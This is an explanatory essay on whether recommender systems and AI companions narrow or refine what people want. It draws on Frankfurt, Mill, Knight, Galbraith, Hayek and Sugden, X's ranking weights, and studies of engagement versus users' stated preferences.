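# Whether recommender systems and AI companions narrow or refine what people want

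## What narrowing and refinement mean, and how the systems learn from users

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. These systems choose the next video on TikTok and YouTube, the posts at the top of a social media feed and many of the songs people hear on Spotify. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. Both adjust to the people who use them and can also influence those people. For example, a music service chooses songs based on what a listener has played, and those songs may shape what the listener comes to want.

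People disagree about whether this does users any good. Some fear that a system that keeps supplying what a person already responds to will leave that person with fewer and cruder wants. Others hope for the opposite. Since before computers existed, liberal writers have argued that wide choice in a market improves people's wants and makes them more individual, and a recommender can draw on a far larger stock than any shop. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "narrower" and "better" to mean several different things.

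### Preferences, and preferences about preferences

A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another. Someone who prefers tea to coffee still prefers it while asleep or in a house with no tea. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports that economists have largely not followed him, and it defines a preference as a comparative evaluation in which a particular person ranks X above Y. Engineers who build recommenders tend to work closer to Samuelson's definition because choices are the data they have.

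A taste is a preference about what one enjoys, such as thrillers over romances, while a value is a preference one would defend with reasons, such as accurate news over exciting news. The two overlap, since some people also defend their tastes with reasons, but the difference matters when a feed satisfies someone's tastes and conflicts with their values.

People also have preferences about their own preferences. A man who watches true-crime videos every night may wish he liked serious novels. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of the person on this capacity in 1971, and course notes from Pomona College set out his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves one to act. Frankfurt's example of a second-order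 desire without a second-order volition is a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug so that he can understand them, but doesn't want to take it.

Frankfurt also compared two addicts who could have identical purchase histories. The unwilling addict craves the drug and takes it, despite wanting not to act on the craving. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, never considers which of his desires he wants to act on.

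Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, applies this to social media feeds. He cites an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their own phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78 percent set binding limits and kept them to the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day. Those people already had a preference about their preferences, but it did not show in their scrolling until they had a way to act on it.

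### Three kinds of narrowing

Narrowing is a fall in the range of things a person is shown, consumes or is able to enjoy. If a music app stops offering jazz to a listener, her exposure narrows immediately. Her consumption also narrows, unless she searches for jazz herself or has albums at home. To find out whether her taste has narrowed, someone would have to play her jazz a year later and see whether she still enjoys it. A platform's own records cover exposure and consumption but not taste.

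The range can also belong to one person or to a crowd. For example, four listeners might each split their time between chart pop and rock, then each end up with a single genre after a music service personalises what it plays to them.

| Listener | Hears before | Hears after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | chart pop, rock | metal |
| Ben | chart pop, rock | techno |
| Carla | chart pop, rock | bluegrass |
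| Dev | chart pop, rock | Afrobeat |
| Genres per listener | 2 | 1 |
| Genres in the whole group | 2 | 4 |

Individual diversity, meaning how varied one person's consumption is, falls from two to one. Aggregate diversity, meaning how varied all users' consumption is as a whole, rises from two to four. A critic could rightly say that Ana is in a rut, even though a bluegrass label has gained a new audience. If the change were reversed, each person would hear more variety and the group as a whole would hear less. The table shows only what people hear, so Ben may still love rock even if he isn't hearing any.

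Counting genres is crude, and so is counting songs. As Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, point out, a simple count rates someone who alternates between two Beatles songs as no less varied than someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Their remedy starts from a map. Spotify's software gives every song a vector of 40 numbers, arranged so that songs which people often put in the same playlists lie close together. A listener's "taste profile" is the average of the songs played, weighted by number of plays, and the diversity score is the average similarity between each song and that profile:

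$$GS(u) = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j \cos(s_j, \mu_u)$$

Here $s_j$ is the vector of song $j$, $w_j$ is how often user $u$ played it, and $\mu_u$ is the user's profile. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For two songs with vectors of equal length, played equally often, the score is the cosine of half the angle between them. If the Beatles songs are 20 degrees apart, their listener scores 0.98. If the funk song and the chant are at right angles, their listener scores 0.71. Listeners with high scores are specialists, and those with low scores are generalists.

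This average summarises what somebody has played, and a song they slept through counts as much as one that made them cry. The name "taste profile" therefore overstates how much it shows about their taste.

### When a change counts as refinement

Refinement is a change in wants that lets a person notice finer differences or enjoy more things, that the person endorses on reflection, and that lasts after the system is withdrawn. A researcher could test each part. To test discrimination, the researcher could play Carla three bluegrass recordings, two of them by the same banjo player, and ask her to pick the odd one out. The test for range is whether she now enjoys music she used to be indifferent to. The test for endorsement is whether she says, when asked in a calm moment, that she is glad of the change. To test persistence, the researcher could take the app away for some months and repeat the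 other tests.

Refinement does not require variety. If Carla listens only to bluegrass for three years and learns to recognise players from a few bars, her consumption is narrow but her taste is refined. An office worker who plays a mix of twenty genres in the background, and could not say afterwards what was on it, has broad consumption and shallow taste. A diversity score would rate the office worker higher. Taste can also narrow as it becomes more refined. A wine drinker who learns to tell vineyards apart may lose the ability to enjoy cheap wine, and may think that the change was worthwhile.

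Endorsement is the criterion most open to objection. The Pomona College notes challenge Frankfurt on whether it matters if causes outside someone's control, such as upbringing, brought their desires into agreement with their wishes about those desires. A system that can change what people want might also change what they are glad to want, and then their approval proves little. Persistence helps, because approval that fades within weeks of leaving the app looks like part of the app's effect. But persistence is not enough on its own, because a craving can continue after its supplier is gone, and the unwilling addict's craving fails only the test of endorsement.

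A person may also start with no preference. Carla had no view on bluegrass before the service played her some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that reflection or experience could fill in only one way from gaps that could be filled in several. If Carla's gap was the first kind, the service helped her discover a taste she was bound to have. If it was the second, the order of the songs may have helped determine her taste. Either way, this may be an induced preference shift, a change that would not have happened without the system. The term doesn't imply blame, since good music teachers also induce such shifts.

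### What a recommender does, step by step

A recommender system starts with a pool of items, and the platform first removes any that break its rules. The pool can contain billions of items, according to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), so the next step, candidate generation, has to be quick and shallow. It leaves perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand items that might suit the user.

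The system then predicts what the user will want. The user has never seen most of the candidates, so the system must infer what people want from what they have done and extend that to things they have never considered. *Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) describes this as the common business of platforms. In practice, the system relies heavily on how similar users treated similar items. On the social network X, according to its documentation, a neural network estimates the probability of various kinds of engagement with each post. Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits, that is used as the measure of success.

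A formula combines the predictions into one number. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* calls this formula the value model, and on most platforms it is mainly a weighted sum. Companies usually keep the weights secret. Twitter (now X) was the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* In August 2026, X released much more code, including the weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one developer's analysis of that release, counts about sixty predicted actions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, each second of viewing 0.004, and a report to the moderators −234.

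Those weights are enough to rank two posts by hand. Both come from accounts the user follows that do not follow her back. One shows a chair a woodworker has just finished, and the other is a politician's insult. The predictions in this example are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Chair | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% → 0.100 | 4% → 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% → 0.050 | 6% → 0.300 |
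| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 5 s → 0.020 | 20 s → 0.080 |
| Report | −234 | 0% → 0 | 0.01% → −0.023 |
| Score | | 0.170 | 0.377 |

The insult scores much higher, even though she is five times as likely to like the chair. If the predicted chance that she would report the insult rose to about one in a thousand, the chair would rank first. The weights multiply only her own predicted behaviour, so reports other people have already filed do not enter the sum directly.

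The system ranks items by score, then adjusts the ranking with further rules. According to the same developer, X cuts an author's second post in a feed to 62.5 percent of its score and marks down posts that closely resemble one another. It can also move one little-seen post by a small account up towards fifteenth or sixteenth place. This is a modest form of exploration, which means showing items the user may or may not like, in order to learn whether they do or to let a taste form.

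Finally, the platform logs what the user did and trains its models on the new records. Spotify recomputed its map of songs every day during the period Anderson and colleagues studied. Training on these records completes a feedback loop in which the system's choices change the user's behaviour, and that behaviour trains the system's next choices. For example, Ben's log fills up with techno partly because the system recommended it to him.

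The log records many kinds of behavior but not the reasons behind them. X's model draws on likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. Brown imagines someone who skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. The log would show the same twelve seconds whether he enjoys such videos and would like more, was drawn in but thinks it a waste of time, watched because he hated it, or wasn't watching at all because his wife had started talking to him.

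These mistakes may not cancel out. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them, apparently because people engage more with what they disagree with. Stated values are also an imperfect standard, because people may flatter themselves in a survey. Still, an angry reply and a friendly one can both raise the same predicted probability of engagement.

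Sometimes the log contains a pattern that the user has missed. Brown describes how the BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines. But he warns that a recommendation that seems to reflect someone's character may be based only on their neighbourhood, and the user usually cannot check.

### What a companion does, step by step

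An AI companion generates replies with a language model instead of ranking items in a catalogue. The model is a neural network that learned from a vast body of text to produce likely continuations, and its developer then trained it further to hold a conversation. Ordinary software supplies a persona, a written description of the character's name, history and manner, which the user can often edit. The software also keeps a memory of facts about the user from earlier conversations, such as a sister's name or a dreaded exam.

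When the user sends a message, the software combines the persona, any memories that seem relevant and the recent conversation into one long text for the model. The model then writes a reply. Some developers have it write several and use a second model to choose one. The app shows the reply, stores the exchange and may add a line to the memory.

A companion can adapt to one person within a day through memory, which leaves the model unchanged, or much more slowly through training, which changes the model for everybody. A developer who trains on ratings collects users' ratings of replies, fits a model that predicts them, and adjusts the language model towards replies with high predicted ratings. A developer who trains on retention uses the same method with a different target, such as whether the user wrote again or came back the next day. A rating is at least a judgement, though a hasty one,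 whereas coming back is only behaviour and is as open to interpretation as those twelve seconds of video. People return out of affection, habit or loneliness, or to continue an argument.

In one respect, an AI companion has far better evidence of what people want than a recommender does, because its users talk to it. They describe their regrets and ambitions, and they state preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing they spent less time on the app. How the system uses such a statement depends on its training target. If the target is retention, the statement matters only so far as it helps predict or bring about the user's next visit.

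The companion learns about the rest of the user's life only from what the user reports. It has no independent record of whether the conversation about the sister led to a phone call, or of how the user felt after closing the app. A user who stops writing may have grown bored or made a friend, and retention data record both as a lost user.

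## The liberal argument that wide choice improves wants

The argument that wide choice improves what people want combines ideas from Victorian philosophy and twentieth-century economics. No single writer set out all of it, and some contributors doubted the conclusion. The argument is roughly as follows. People learn nearly all their wants from what others make and enjoy. Where many suppliers compete, none of them controls that learning. Each person has to compare and choose, which trains their judgement, and most people hope to develop better wants. Their wants should therefore become finer and more their own over time.

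### Choosing as practice

The part of the argument about training comes from *On Liberty* (1859) by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who thought of judgement as something like a muscle. He argued that people exercise perception, judgement, moral preference and what he called "discriminative feeling" only when they make a choice. Someone who follows a custom because it is the custom makes no choice, and so gets no practice in telling what is best or in wanting it. Mill thought that practice improves people's desires as well as their ability to judge.

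Mill admitted that people might arrive at a good life without choosing for themselves, if others guided them well. But he thought it matters what sort of people do things, as well as what they do. He imagined automatons that could build houses, grow corn and even say prayers, and thought it would be a loss to exchange living people for them, however stunted those people were. This is a claim about what is valuable, so no experiment could settle it. Researchers could, however, test his claim about practice, which implies that people who do more of their own choosing should get better at telling things apart. Mill offered little support for that claim beyond comparing mental and moral powers to muscles.

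He did not value effort for its own sake either. In *The Principles of Political Economy* he called the difficulties of life the natural stimulus to judgement and self-control, but added that people should get rid of as many as they can rather than maintain a supply of them, as hunters do with game. On this view, an easier way of finding music would be no loss unless people also stopped using their judgement.

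A person's choices can also benefit other people. Nobody knows in advance which ways of living are good, so Mill wanted people to try many of them. He expected only a few of these "experiments of living" to improve on established practice, but everyone else could learn from those few.

Variety is also useful simply because people differ. Mill observed that boots fit only if a bootmaker has measured the customer or the customer can search a full warehouse, and that a life is harder to fit than a foot. He was arguing against forcing one pattern on everybody, and he did not pursue a difference between the two ways of getting boots. Both customers get a good fit, but only the one in the warehouse gets practice at choosing. A recommender is rather like a bootmaker with a warehouse, so it could find people things that suit them very well while giving them very little of that practice.

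### Mill's doubts

Mill thought that commerce was helping to make people more alike. He took from the Prussian writer Wilhelm von Humboldt the idea that human development needs "freedom, and a variety of situations", and he believed that the variety was disappearing. In his view, people of different ranks and trades had once lived in what amounted to different worlds, but now they read, heard and saw the same things. He listed better communications, wider education and the growth of commerce among the causes. Someone who argues that markets make people more individual can therefore use Mill's account of how choosing develops a person, but can't cite him for the claim that markets supply the right choices.

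His *Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, contains a more serious difficulty. Mill defended leaving people alone as the general rule, but asked whether buyers can judge what they are buying. He thought they usually can judge material goods, since nobody can overrule a person about their own tastes, but often cannot judge things that improve a person's character. "The uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation," he wrote, adding that the people who most need it usually want it least.

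This complicates the idea that choosing trains judgement. People may develop judgement by choosing, but they already need some to choose the things that would develop it. Someone who has never enjoyed a poem does not look for a harder one. Mill also held that we should presume in favour of a person's own judgement only where that judgement rests on actual experience, especially present experience. He was writing about irrevocable contracts, but the point applies equally well to tastes a person has yet to acquire.

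Mill's answer was education. The choosers in *On Liberty* are adults who have been taught what earlier generations learned and who then interpret it in their own way. In the *Principles* he allowed the state to provide schooling and require parents to have their children taught. But he insisted that it must not have a monopoly or bribe anyone to prefer its schools, because a government that could mould people's opinions and sentiments from youth could do what it liked with them. A century later, economists argued about whether a business could acquire such power.

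### Wanting better wants

Practice might make people better at getting what they already want without changing what they want. The argument therefore needs a reason why wants should improve, and the American economist Frank Knight offered one in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation* (1922). Economists took wants as fixed facts and reasoned from them. Knight replied that wants naturally grow. He wrote that the ordinary person chiefly wants "more, and better wants", and that people strive for what they think they ought to want far more than for what their untrained preferences suggest.

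On this view, the object of a want is provisional. Knight compared it to chess, where players act as if nothing in life mattered more than capturing the opponent's pieces, though none of them believe this. Similarly, someone who buys their first opera ticket may hope to have a pleasant evening and also to become a person who likes opera. In Frankfurt's terms, Knight thought that most people have second-order desires, or desires about what to want, and that these guide what they buy.

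Knight saw that if the good is simply satisfaction, then the best wants are small ones that are easy to satisfy, and anyone who creates new wants does harm. He thought people don't live that way, and that the real achievement is cultivating taste.

He offered this as a plain fact about common sense, without systematic evidence, and one of his own observations casts doubt on it. He said unreflective people are the most convinced that some tastes are wrong, and are inclined to despise a man with the wrong tastes or even beat him up. So what people think they ought to want may be only what their neighbours want. Mill had complained of this in people who asked what suited their position and never what they preferred.

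Knight also denied that there are rules for telling better wants from worse. He quoted a colleague's epigram that the only test of goodness is that good people approve of it on reflection, and the test of good people is that they choose the good. This reasoning is circular, and using endorsement to test whether wants have been refined runs into much the same problem.

### Galbraith's objection

Economists already knew that businesses create wants. Knight cited J. M. Clark's 1918 remark that one department of a firm produces the desires that its other departments satisfy. John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) used this observation to attack the case for ever-rising production in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*.

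Economists had defended more production by arguing that it satisfies urgent wants. Galbraith thought this defence worked only if the wants arose independently of the production. He imagined a man assailed each morning by demons that gave him a passion for silk shirts, or chamber pots, or orange squash. It would make sense to supply him with these goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might wonder whether he should get rid of the demons instead of acquiring more goods.

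Galbraith argued that production in a rich society creates wants both passively, when people want what their neighbours buy, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship. He took the success of advertising as evidence that these wants were not urgent, because a hungry man does not have to be told that he needs food. On his account, persuasion works only on people so far from physical need that they do not already know what they want.

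Galbraith's conclusion was more modest than his demon analogy might suggest. He said we can no longer assume that people are better off at a higher level of production, and that they may be just as well off at a lower one. A household might want ten things and have seven, then some years later want seventeen and have fourteen. It owns twice as much but is still three short. The household has gained nothing if well-being depends on the shortfall, but it may have gained a lot if well-being depends on what it gets out of the things it owns. Galbraith's reasoning relies on the shortfall, a measure Knight had already rejected.

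### Hayek's reply

Friedrich Hayek agreed with much of this in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), but denied that a learned want must be unimportant. He thought that innate wants probably stop at food, shelter and sex, and that people learn all the others by seeing other people enjoy things.

Hayek's main example was literature. No one would feel a need for novels if nobody had ever written any, and Hayek said that his own taste for Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope and C. P. Snow did not originate with him. If wants that production creates are worth little, then a taste for literature or any other art is worth little too. Schools deliberately instil a taste for literature, and even employ writers to help, so by Galbraith's principle they would be open to the same objection as soap advertisers.

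Hayek's argument seems to refute Galbraith's principle as he stated it, that wants must originate with a person to be urgent. But because the origin of a want does not settle its worth, the argument does not show that learned wants are worth having or that they tend to improve. People can learn to like slot machines as well as Austen, and Hayek did not propose a test of refinement that would distinguish the two tastes.

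Hayek then turned to Galbraith's statements that wants are "dependent on" production, that they are its "fruits", and that production "creates" them. He thought this wording suggested, without saying so, the stronger claim that producers *determine* what consumers want. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity. At this point, his defence therefore depends on the factual claim that producers cannot do this.

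Hayek gave several reasons for thinking that no producer has such power. A producer's success depends on what the others do and on many other influences on the customer. Producers all try to make their products attractive, but they do not coordinate, and their joint efforts are only part of what shapes people's wants. Each customer can still choose among all the competing offers. Customers also influence one another, and Hayek thought that even if each consumer came under pressure from only one producer, the much more powerful example of other people would soon offset the harm.

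Hayek's reply is incomplete because it mostly concerns individual producers, while Galbraith was complaining about production as a whole. Rival carmakers may cancel out each other's influence on which car people buy while all encouraging them to own one. No one promotes free pastimes such as spending an afternoon on a park bench. Sellers can therefore move people towards things that can be sold without coordinating, even though no single seller determines what anybody wants. Hayek did argue that even people who spend unwisely may have important unmet needs, but this supports production without showing that wants get better.

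"Determine" is also a very strong word. An advertisement that raises someone's chance of buying a product from 10 to 40 percent matters a good deal, even though it doesn't determine the purchase. Hayek did not say how much influence it would take for his concession to apply. If he meant complete control, his claim holds, but only because almost nothing could count as evidence against it. It makes more sense to treat influence as a matter of degree and examine what is supposed to limit it.

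One of those limits, the example of other consumers, is less reliable than Hayek suggested. He describes a producer swaying some consumers, whose example then influences the rest, so example can spread a producer's influence as well as offset it. If a campaign has persuaded all of Ana's friends to buy the same brand of running shoe, watching them will not help her resist it. Their example can offset the campaign only if some of them have come under other influences and she can see what they chose.

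### The five conditions

The liberal argument depends on five conditions. The first three come from Hayek's reply, the fourth from Mill and the fifth from Knight, though none of them drew up such a list.

1. **No single supplier can determine a person's wants.** Hayek's concession to Galbraith makes this explicit. Since influence comes in degrees, the practical question is how far one supplier can move someone's wants.
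2. **The person can see and choose among rival offers.** Hayek described people finding out what they want by looking at what their neighbours do and at displays, catalogues and advertisements. A rival offer that someone never comes across does not limit anybody's influence over them.
3. **The example of other people offsets any one supplier's influence.** People must be able to see what others choose, and the same supplier must not have persuaded them all.
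4. **The person does the comparing and deciding.** Otherwise a taste may change, and may even suit the person well, without giving them Mill's practice in discerning or desiring what is best.
5. **Choices express what people think they should want as well as impulse.** If they express impulse alone, suppliers who respond to choices will respond to impulse alone, and Knight's reason for expecting wants to improve no longer applies.

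Condition 1 is believable largely because of conditions 2 and 3. Hayek treated the example of others as a backup that would protect people even where they faced only one seller. But all three conditions could hold without anyone's wants improving. For example, a man who buys on impulse from a hundred competing stalls, in a town full of people with different habits, is under no one seller's control, but he may never develop any taste. Improvement depends on conditions 4 and 5, along with enough early education to get started.

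There is some tension between conditions 3 and 4. Someone who copies the neighbours may escape a seller's influence, but Mill said that people who let the world choose for them need only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation. His solution was to treat other people's experience as evidence. A person can look at how a neighbour lives, ask whether it would suit someone of their own character, and then decide. The neighbour's example gives them another option but leaves the decision to them. If they simply copy the crowd, condition 3 may hold, but condition 4 fails.

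If a condition fails, there is one less reason to expect wants to improve, but this does not prove that they have become worse. How much the failure matters depends on what else is shaping the person.

### Whether markets form character

The British political philosopher John Gray once made a broader claim about character as a whole. He held that market economies bring out the virtues of an autonomous agent, someone with a distinct identity who directs and partly creates their own life. On this view, people become able to decide for themselves by having to do it. Even then, he did not think the market could do this alone. According to *Beyond New Right*, an Acton Institute review of one of his books, Gray believed that people need their basic needs met to flourish, and that autonomy therefore implies a welfare state as well as a market.

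The philosopher John O'Neill criticised this line of thought in *The Market* (1998). He accused Hayek of confusing independence from another person's arbitrary will with acting for reasons of one's own. A market may give someone the first kind of freedom without the second. A man who drifts from one impulse to the next without interference is not directing his life in any sense that Gray would have admired.

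O'Neill also thought that people could have too much of what Gray praised. Character requires some settled dispositions and commitments. O'Neill acknowledged that markets free people from fixed places in society, which he considered a gain, but he thought they also gradually weaken those commitments. Someone who reconsidered everything every month would choose constantly but have little character for the choices to express. The abilities needed to choose well come largely from families, schools and associations, which he thought a free market would not adequately provide for and might damage.

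A defender of Hayek can answer that liberals have never imagined people growing up without families or schools, and that Hayek valued independence and self-reliance for their own sake. This is a fair defense, but the liberal argument still depends on things that happen outside the market, as Mill's did when he put education first.

Gray later took a harsher view of markets, a change that Prospect's *The reactionary progressive* dates to the late 1980s and early 1990s. In *False Dawn*, he argued that imposing the Anglo-American free market on the whole world would end in disaster. But he did not replace one sweeping claim about character with its opposite. Gray (2008) recommended comparing realistic alternatives and understanding how different systems encourage different types of person. The same approach would help critics of recommenders. A streaming service, for example, may give its listeners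 less practice in choosing than Mill would have liked, but more than the radio station they used to leave on all day.

### A liberalism that does not need wants to improve

Some liberals defend wide choice without claiming that it improves wants. The economist Robert Sugden, in *Disengaging liberalism from rationality*, argues that markets are valuable because they let people get whatever they want and are willing to pay for, when they want it. His argument applies even to wants that are irrational, induced by a firm, or later regretted.

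Sugden is arguing against behavioural economists who judge people's choices by what they would "really" prefer if they made no errors and had perfect self-control. He doubts that such preferences exist. He cites a classroom experiment in which Jack Knetsch gave each participant a mug and then offered to exchange it for a chocolate bar. 89 percent kept the mug. In another session he gave out the chocolate first, and 90 percent kept the chocolate. Many of these people evidently preferred whichever item they already had. A ruler can show which line in an optical illusion is longer, but Sugden says nobody has found a comparable way to check people's preferences.

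This is a problem for condition 5 as well, because what people think they should want may depend on how and when someone asks them. Their reflections still have some value as evidence, but a wish that stays the same across many occasions is better evidence than one answer. So a designer who claims to know a user's true preferences needs more support than one calm conversation.

Sugden's favourite test case is a shop selling cinnamon buns in an airport. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe travellers giving in to the smell despite their good intentions. Sugden imagines himself as one of these travellers. His flight is late, he is tired and bored, and he had no plans to eat a bun until he smelled one. The company chose the location and designed the aroma to produce this desire. He still wants the bun at that moment, and he thinks he has reason to value a system in which firms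 look for such wants. He adds that persuasion through psychological cues is also normal in politics, journalism and religion.

He bases this on a mathematical result he calls the Strong Market Opportunity Theorem. Under the theorem, in a market where each good has one price and the amounts people want to buy and sell are equal, any group of consumers has the opportunity to make all exchanges among themselves except those that would leave any of them plainly worse off in money than trading at market prices would.

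Suppose that an apple costs $1 and a bun costs $3. Joe could swap three apples for one of Jane's buns, but he could also sell three apples and buy a bun in the market, and Jane could do the reverse. If Jane asks for four apples, Joe would be giving up $4 for something that costs $3, so he does better in the market. If she accepts two, she gives up a $3 bun for $2 worth of apples. Every possible swap is therefore either already available in the market or a bad deal for one of them. The proof doesn't assume that Joe has good reasons for wanting a bun, or that he will still want one next week.

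Evidence that people's tastes have narrowed does not count against Sugden's defence of the market. If Ben comes to like only techno, and can buy all the techno he wants at the going price, the market has succeeded by Sugden's standard. The defence has other limits, because Sugden assumes that persuasion is not deceptive, that traders do not collude, and that consumers don't knowingly pay more than they have to. It also seems to need a version of condition 2, since an offer that a person can't find is not much of an opportunity. So it could matter to Sugden if people are shown a narrower range of things, but not if they come to like a narrower range. Both could matter to Mill and Knight, who cared about the development of taste.

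Sugden's view is hardest to accept for wants that people wish they did not have. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has no obvious reason to be glad that a dealer is always nearby. Most participants in the phone experiment Brown described chose binding limits on their own use, deliberately giving up opportunities. Sugden could reply that people also want screen-time locks, and that a market can sell them. That seems right, although the person then has to buy protection from one firm against another. Sugden's traveller also has to pay for the bun, which gives him a moment to decide whether he wants it enough, while someone scrolling through a free feed never has to make that decision about the next video.

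## What changes when suppliers are paid for attention

When Sugden's traveller pays $3 for his bun, the bakery learns that he wants it at that moment more than anything else he could buy for $3. A minute spent watching video gives a company weaker evidence of what the viewer wants. On many apps the next video starts unless the viewer stops it, so the minute shows only that nothing made him leave.

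This difference matters most for condition 5, that choices express what people think they should want as well as impulse. A company that judges what people want by how much time they spend may be learning mostly about impulse. The difference also matters for condition 1, that no single supplier can determine a person's wants, because a company that earns more from longer sessions has a reason to increase the desire to keep watching.

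### How companies come to measure engagement

A company that sells advertising has a reason to track viewing time, since each extra minute makes room for more advertisements. A subscription company earns the same fee however long a customer watches, but it needs to know who will renew. Renewals are too infrequent to show whether last night's recommendation was a good one, while viewing time and return visits can be measured the next morning, so they are convenient predictors of renewal. Staff who spend years trying to raise these numbers may begin to treat them as the goal.

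McCord and Koralus argue in *Same Radio, Different Citizens* that a medium's source of funding gradually determines its purpose, whatever its founders intended. Their example is radio in the 1930s and 1940s. A licence fee let the BBC broadcast demanding programmes, while American stations funded by advertising found that less demanding programmes drew larger audiences. This is a historical sketch, and the two countries differed in other ways. McCord and Koralus concede that the BBC later developed problems, and that even a social network with a permanent endowment would need to attract some attention to survive.

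Payment also leaves some ambiguity. A monthly fee shows that a customer values the whole catalogue at that price, but not which programmes made it worth paying. An automatic renewal may show only that the customer forgot to cancel.

### Two selves and one record

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, worked out what a company can get wrong when it learns about its users only from their behaviour. They compare the company to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach, so a kind host who refills it could be making things worse. The company in their model also wants its users to be happy, but it sees only how long they stay, so any harm comes from misreading them and not from greed.

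Each user in the model has two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If the impulsive self likes the item on the screen, the user goes straight to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time the impulsive self is likely to waste.

Four numbers describe a session. Each item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average to the reflective self while that self is still interested. Spending the same time elsewhere is worth $W$. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability $q$. An item hooks the impulsive self with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

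The reflective self stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar{v}-W$ from each. After that, the user remains only while the impulsive self keeps going, which lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of those costs $W$ in lost time. The considered benefit $S$, meaning the value of the session to the reflective self, and the session length $T$ therefore have these expected values:

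$$S = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the user never opens the app, and both are zero.

Suppose each video is worth 2 to Dev, spending the same time elsewhere is worth 1, and after each video he has a 90 percent chance of wanting another, so he wants ten videos on average. The company then tries selections that make him increasingly likely to want another video but are no more valuable to him.

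| Chance that a video hooks the impulsive self | Videos per session | Considered benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 92% | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the fourth, Dev's sessions almost double in length while he loses nine tenths of the benefit. The company's figures keep improving until he suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why some of the heaviest users of social media go "cold turkey".

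The company could also have lengthened his sessions by finding videos that made him want, on reflection, to watch for longer. If he came to want 19 videos on average and never watched on impulse, he would watch 19 and gain 19. His average session in the log would be the same length as in the fourth row, where he gains 1.

Moreishness can benefit viewers when more moreish videos are also better. Suppose a video's value rises steadily from 2 to 3 as the chance that it hooks Dev rises from 0 to 100 percent. He then benefits most, by about 14.7, when 68 percent of videos hook him. His sessions are longest at about 95 percent, when he watches between 29 and 30 videos and gains nothing. A company can misread engagement even when impulse plays no part. For example, someone may watch a long series of instructional videos when a short series would have solved their problem.

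Engagement is a reasonable guide if little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they meant to stay and comparing the answers with how long they stayed. Their model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which Sugden would dispute, and that tastes are fixed. Dev watches more without coming to like anything new, so the model explains how a company can misjudge his wants but not how it might change them.

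### Evidence of the gap

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for a gap between what Twitter's engagement ranking showed people and what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets in mixed order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

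Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking chose to the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary). But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones, and judged the people who wrote them to be much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranking than without it. The gap in this study between what the ranking chose and what participants preferred is therefore mainly in political tweets, and it is modest even there. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured their feeds at a single point in time.

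Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by what that person had said they wanted. The new feeds were less angry and more cheerful, but they contained fewer tweets from the other political side. They also had less abuse of the reader's own side but about as much of the opposing side. Knight expected that people's ideas about what they ought to want would improve what they did want. Here, ranking tweets by what people said they wanted made their feeds calmer but more one-sided, although a larger pool of tweets might have included civil opponents they would have been glad to read.

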